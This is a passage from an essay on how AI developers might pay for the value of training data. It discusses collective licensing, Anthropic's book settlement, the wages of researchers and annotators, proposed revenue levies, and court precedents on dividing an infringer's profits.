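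The Internet Licensing Collective bargains for many publishers at once and had over 3,000 media brands at its launch, according to Seyfferth's *Yahoo Scout wird erster Kunde des Lizenzkollektivs ILC* (2026). Yahoo became its first customer in November 2026 and will use the members' content in its AI search engine, Scout. Yahoo pays a single fee, set as a percentage of revenue that rises as revenue grows, according to Guaglione's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* (2026). The collective's co-founder, Doug Leeds, declined to give the amount.

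The publishers helped write the rules for dividing the fee. Payments depend on how much of a publisher's content Yahoo uses, how it uses it and whether it credits the publisher, according to a passage Deck (2026) quotes for Nieman Lab. An article used only to check a fact might earn less than one used more fully. A log can record these uses, so the collective doesn't have to estimate how any article changed the model.

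On the day of Yahoo's deal, the consulting firm Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. For Anthropic, that would have been $2.4 billion to $5.7 billion in the first half of 2026, when its adjusted profit was $1.6 billion. The estimate comes from an economic model that accounts for how AI systems improve with more training data. It may partly reflect how much developers benefit from text, but they could not easily pay that much now.

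### About $3,000 a book

The largest payment so far is the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a case over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. Judge Alsup had refused to excuse the downloading as fair use. The court approved the settlement on July 20, 2026.

In the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained the amount of Anthropic's settlement with copyright owners. It came to about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books, four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. The owners might have lost at trial and received nothing. Anthropic also had reason to settle, because statutory damages can reach $150,000 a work. For all the books, damages at the usual minimum would have totaled about $362 million, and at the maximum about $72 billion.

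This reasoning did not depend on how much the books improved Claude. The payment is the same for every book, and authors and publishers divide it by contract or a default split. Owners had claimed 440,490 of the books by April. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculates that this leaves about $3,127 for each claimed book after legal fees and other costs.

The settlement list includes only books whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time, so an unregistered novel earns nothing even if it was as useful to Anthropic as a registered one. Paying the same amount for each listed book is easier to defend, since valuing them separately would have meant almost half a million disputes. This division was practical, and 91% of the listed books drew a claim. But $3,000 per book is a poor guide to the price of a training license. The settlement covers only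 past copying, doesn't resolve claims about what Claude writes, and requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, as the Authors Guild notes.

### Researchers and annotators

People who sell their labor to AI companies bargain too, with very unequal results. In 2025, The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. Two years earlier, TIME had reported that workers in Kenya who labeled violent and abusive text for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. At 2,000 hours a year, Deitke's offer comes to about $31,000 an hour, more than 15,000 times the labelers' highest hourly pay.

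The offer could be rational. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in six months, so a researcher who made that spending 1% more productive would be worth about $89 million over the same period. Several rich companies want the few people who might do this, and hiring one away from a competitor also weakens that competitor. By contrast, Mercor's 30,000 contractors together earn $4 million a day, and a year of their combined pay would cover about 23 researchers on Deitke's terms.

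This doesn't mean that 23 researchers contribute as much as 30,000 contractors. Suppose 10,000 annotators together add $50 million to a model's value, and another 20,000 equally good people would do the work for $2 an hour. The developer can replace any annotator who asks for $3, so the wage stays at $2 even if the value they add doubles. If all 10,000 refused to work and nobody replaced them, the developer would stand to lose $50 million.

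Pay also differs widely among people who do similar work. The lawyers who grade answers for $400 an hour earn at least 200 times as much as the Kenyan workers did. Some of the difference reflects expertise, but the lawyers can also go back to practicing law, while the Kenyan workers had much poorer alternatives. These wages show what it costs to hire one more worker of a given type, not how much all the workers of that type contributed.

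### Rates set by law

Private deals also leave out people whose work is worth less than a contract would cost. If a novel adds $500 to a model's value and the lawyers charge $1,000, the author and developer won't sign a contract, no matter how they would split the $500. A statute could fix this by making developers pay into a common fund.

*Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), by the European think tank Open Future, proposes a fund for the European Union. Companies that sell access to AI models in the EU would pay into it a percentage of their revenue from those sales, wherever they trained the models. In return, owners of publicly available material would lose their right to opt out of training. Creators and other rights holders would get most of the money through collecting societies, and the rest would go to libraries, archives, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters.

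The proposal is a discussion paper for a European Commission consultation. It has no draft law attached and doesn't give a rate or the size of each group's share. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* discusses a suggestion by Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, to charge generative AI companies an interim fee of 5% to 7% of their global revenue. That fee would have cost Anthropic $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion for the first half of 2026. In March 2026, the Parliament adopted a resolution on AI and copyright that doesn't oblige developers to pay anything, and Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* finds no clear route in it to a working payment system.

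Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, also wants a levy on revenue. According to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, the money would support new creative work and the cultural sector, and developers would get protection from lawsuits over training on material available online. A European Parliament (2025) study likewise says policy should sustain the flow of new work, and cites evidence that creators produce less after learning that developers train on their work. On this view, a government could raise the rate if creators' output fell and lower it if their output held up.

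In *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), most members of an Indian government committee recommended letting developers train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access, in exchange for royalties. The proposal, which is not law, would not let copyright owners refuse. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and asked for free use with a right for owners to opt out.

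A government-appointed panel would set the rate, and the courts could review it. According to LatestLY, the panel would include lawyers, economists, technical experts and representatives of both sides, and would revisit the rate every three years. The committee preferred a flat percentage of global revenue, with back payments for past training. A central body would split the money among types of work, such as music and books, based on how much developers used each type.

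If 20 countries each charged a developer 5% of its global revenue, the developer would owe all of it. Open Future's proposal avoids this by counting only sales in the EU.

India's plan has stalled. The committee promised a second paper, on works generated by AI, within two months of December 2025, but it had still not appeared in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The Delhi court's reasoning also gives developers less reason to accept a royalty. The judge thought language models would be uneconomic to develop if developers needed licenses from many sources. This objection is weaker against the committee's plan, under which a developer would need only one license.

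ITIF, an American technology think tank, objects in *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026) that nobody has a feasible way to pay rights holders in proportion to each work's contribution. The evidence on attribution mostly supports this, but the objection applies only to dividing the fund by contribution. A legislature could instead set a rate and pay by registered work or recorded use. Deciding who receives the money is harder. The legal scholar Elena Izyumenko argues that payments to copyright owners may never reach the people who wrote or performed the work, because the owners are often publishers, labels and studios. Rijo (2026) covers her paper in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*. Open Future would reserve a share for authors and performers for this reason.

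### Paying for harm instead

The economist Joshua Gans would drop contribution from the calculation altogether. In *Permission to Learn*, an essay from October 2026, Gans proposes that developers may train on any work without asking, but must compensate creators who lose enough income once the model is in use:

payment = profit if the AI had never existed − actual profit

Creators could claim only if their loss exceeded some threshold, which Gans doesn't specify. Suppose an illustrator who would have kept earning $60,000 a year now earns $40,000 because clients use an image generator. If the threshold is $5,000, the developer owes $20,000. The owner of a mathematics archive that greatly improved the same developer's models gets nothing if the archive's sales held up.

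Brinsa (2026) reports in *Involuntary Credit* that several of Gans's own books were in Books3, the pirated collection, and that Gans says this shows neither what they contributed nor whether a model cost any sales. Lost income is at least something courts already estimate, but the estimate requires a baseline. Gans's baseline differs from the one in *Kadrey*, where the court imagined models trained without copyrighted books. If such a model would have cost the illustrator $12,000 a year anyway, training on copyrighted pictures caused only $8,000 of the $20,000 loss, but Gans's rule would pay the full amount.

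In an earlier piece for the Rotman School of Management, Gans described creators under this system as "effectively insured against loss", provided the losses aren't large enough to ruin the AI company. In the underlying economic model, negotiation with large developers is impossible and everyone can see each creator's loss after the AI model's release. According to The Living Library's *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Gans found that copyright protection does better than no protection when developers can negotiate with creators, as with small AI models.

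Real losses are harder to prove. The illustrator would need an expert to show that AI caused the loss, rather than a recession or a change in fashion, and the expert might cost more than $20,000. Gans concedes that small creators may struggle to collect. Brinsa adds that an American court could allow free training without Congress ever creating the compensation meant to accompany it. Congress has not created it so far. Gans has submitted the economic argument to the court hearing the copyright cases against OpenAI.

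### How judges divide profits

When a company has used someone's work unlawfully, a court may have to divide the profits even if no one can measure each party's share. In 1932, MGM released *Letty Lynton*, a Joan Crawford film that copied parts of *Dishonored Lady*, a play by Edward Sheldon and Margaret Ayer Barnes. The film made a net profit of $587,604, and the trial court gave the playwrights all of it.

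An appeals court reduced this to a fifth, about $117,500, and the Supreme Court agreed in *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1940). Much of the profit came from the stars, the direction and the studio's other work, and the law was meant to recover gains from the infringement, not to punish MGM. Expert witnesses had put the play's contribution at 5% to 12%. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the appeals court, deliberately set a higher figure so that any error would favor the playwrights, because MGM had mixed their play with its own material.

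Patent owners faced the opposite rule. In *Garretson v. Clark* (1884), the patent covered an improvement to a mop-head clamp. The Supreme Court required the owner to separate the profits due to the improvement from those due to the rest of the mop, using reliable evidence, or to show that the whole mop owed its value to the improvement. The owner did neither and received only nominal damages. Neither court could measure the contribution exactly, but the playwrights got a generous share and the patent owner almost nothing, largely because the burden of proving the division fell on different sides.

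US copyright law still favors the owner when courts divide an infringer's profits. The owner has to prove only the infringer's revenue, while the infringer has to prove its costs and whatever part of the profit came from sources other than the copyrighted work. Courts no longer award the infringer's profits for ordinary patents. They often award a reasonable royalty instead, based on what the two sides would have agreed to before the infringement began.

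Expert witnesses used to begin that imaginary negotiation with a rule of thumb that gave the patent's owner 25% of the expected profit. The consultant Robert Goldscheider popularized it after studying a set of licenses from the 1950s. In *Uniloc v. Microsoft* (2011), the patent covered a way to stop people from installing copied software. Uniloc's expert took a value of $10 per copy from a Microsoft document, applied the 25% rule, and multiplied the resulting $2.50 by about 226 million copies to get $565 million.

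The appeals court called the rule "a fundamentally flawed tool" because it had no connection to this patent, this product or these companies. Adjusting the 25% up or down didn't help, since the starting point was still arbitrary. In *VirnetX v. Cisco* (2014), the same court likewise ruled that an expert could not start from Nash's equal split without showing that the assumptions behind his theorem fitted the case. By that standard, the $30 million fee in the bargaining example would need evidence that the publisher and developer were equally strong.

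Courts usually have to decide only one claim, which is easier than dividing all of a model's value, as a developer would have to. But this also means that no judge checks whether the awards in separate cases exceed the total profit. Suppose the developer of the $100 million model stole both the data and the methods used to build it, and made a profit of $20 million. Without the data, the model would lose 60% of its value, so one court might award the data's owner 60% of the profit, or $12 million. Without the methods, it would lose 70%, so another court might award their owner $14 million. The two awards would total $26 million, which is $6 million more than the profit.

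In *Microsoft v. Motorola* (2013), a dispute over the wireless technology in the Xbox, the judge considered what the royalties would total if every patent owner asked for as much as Motorola. Motorola was asking for 1.15% to 1.73% of the product's price for its patents on a wireless standard. At least 92 companies owned patents on that standard, so the total would have exceeded the price of the Xbox.
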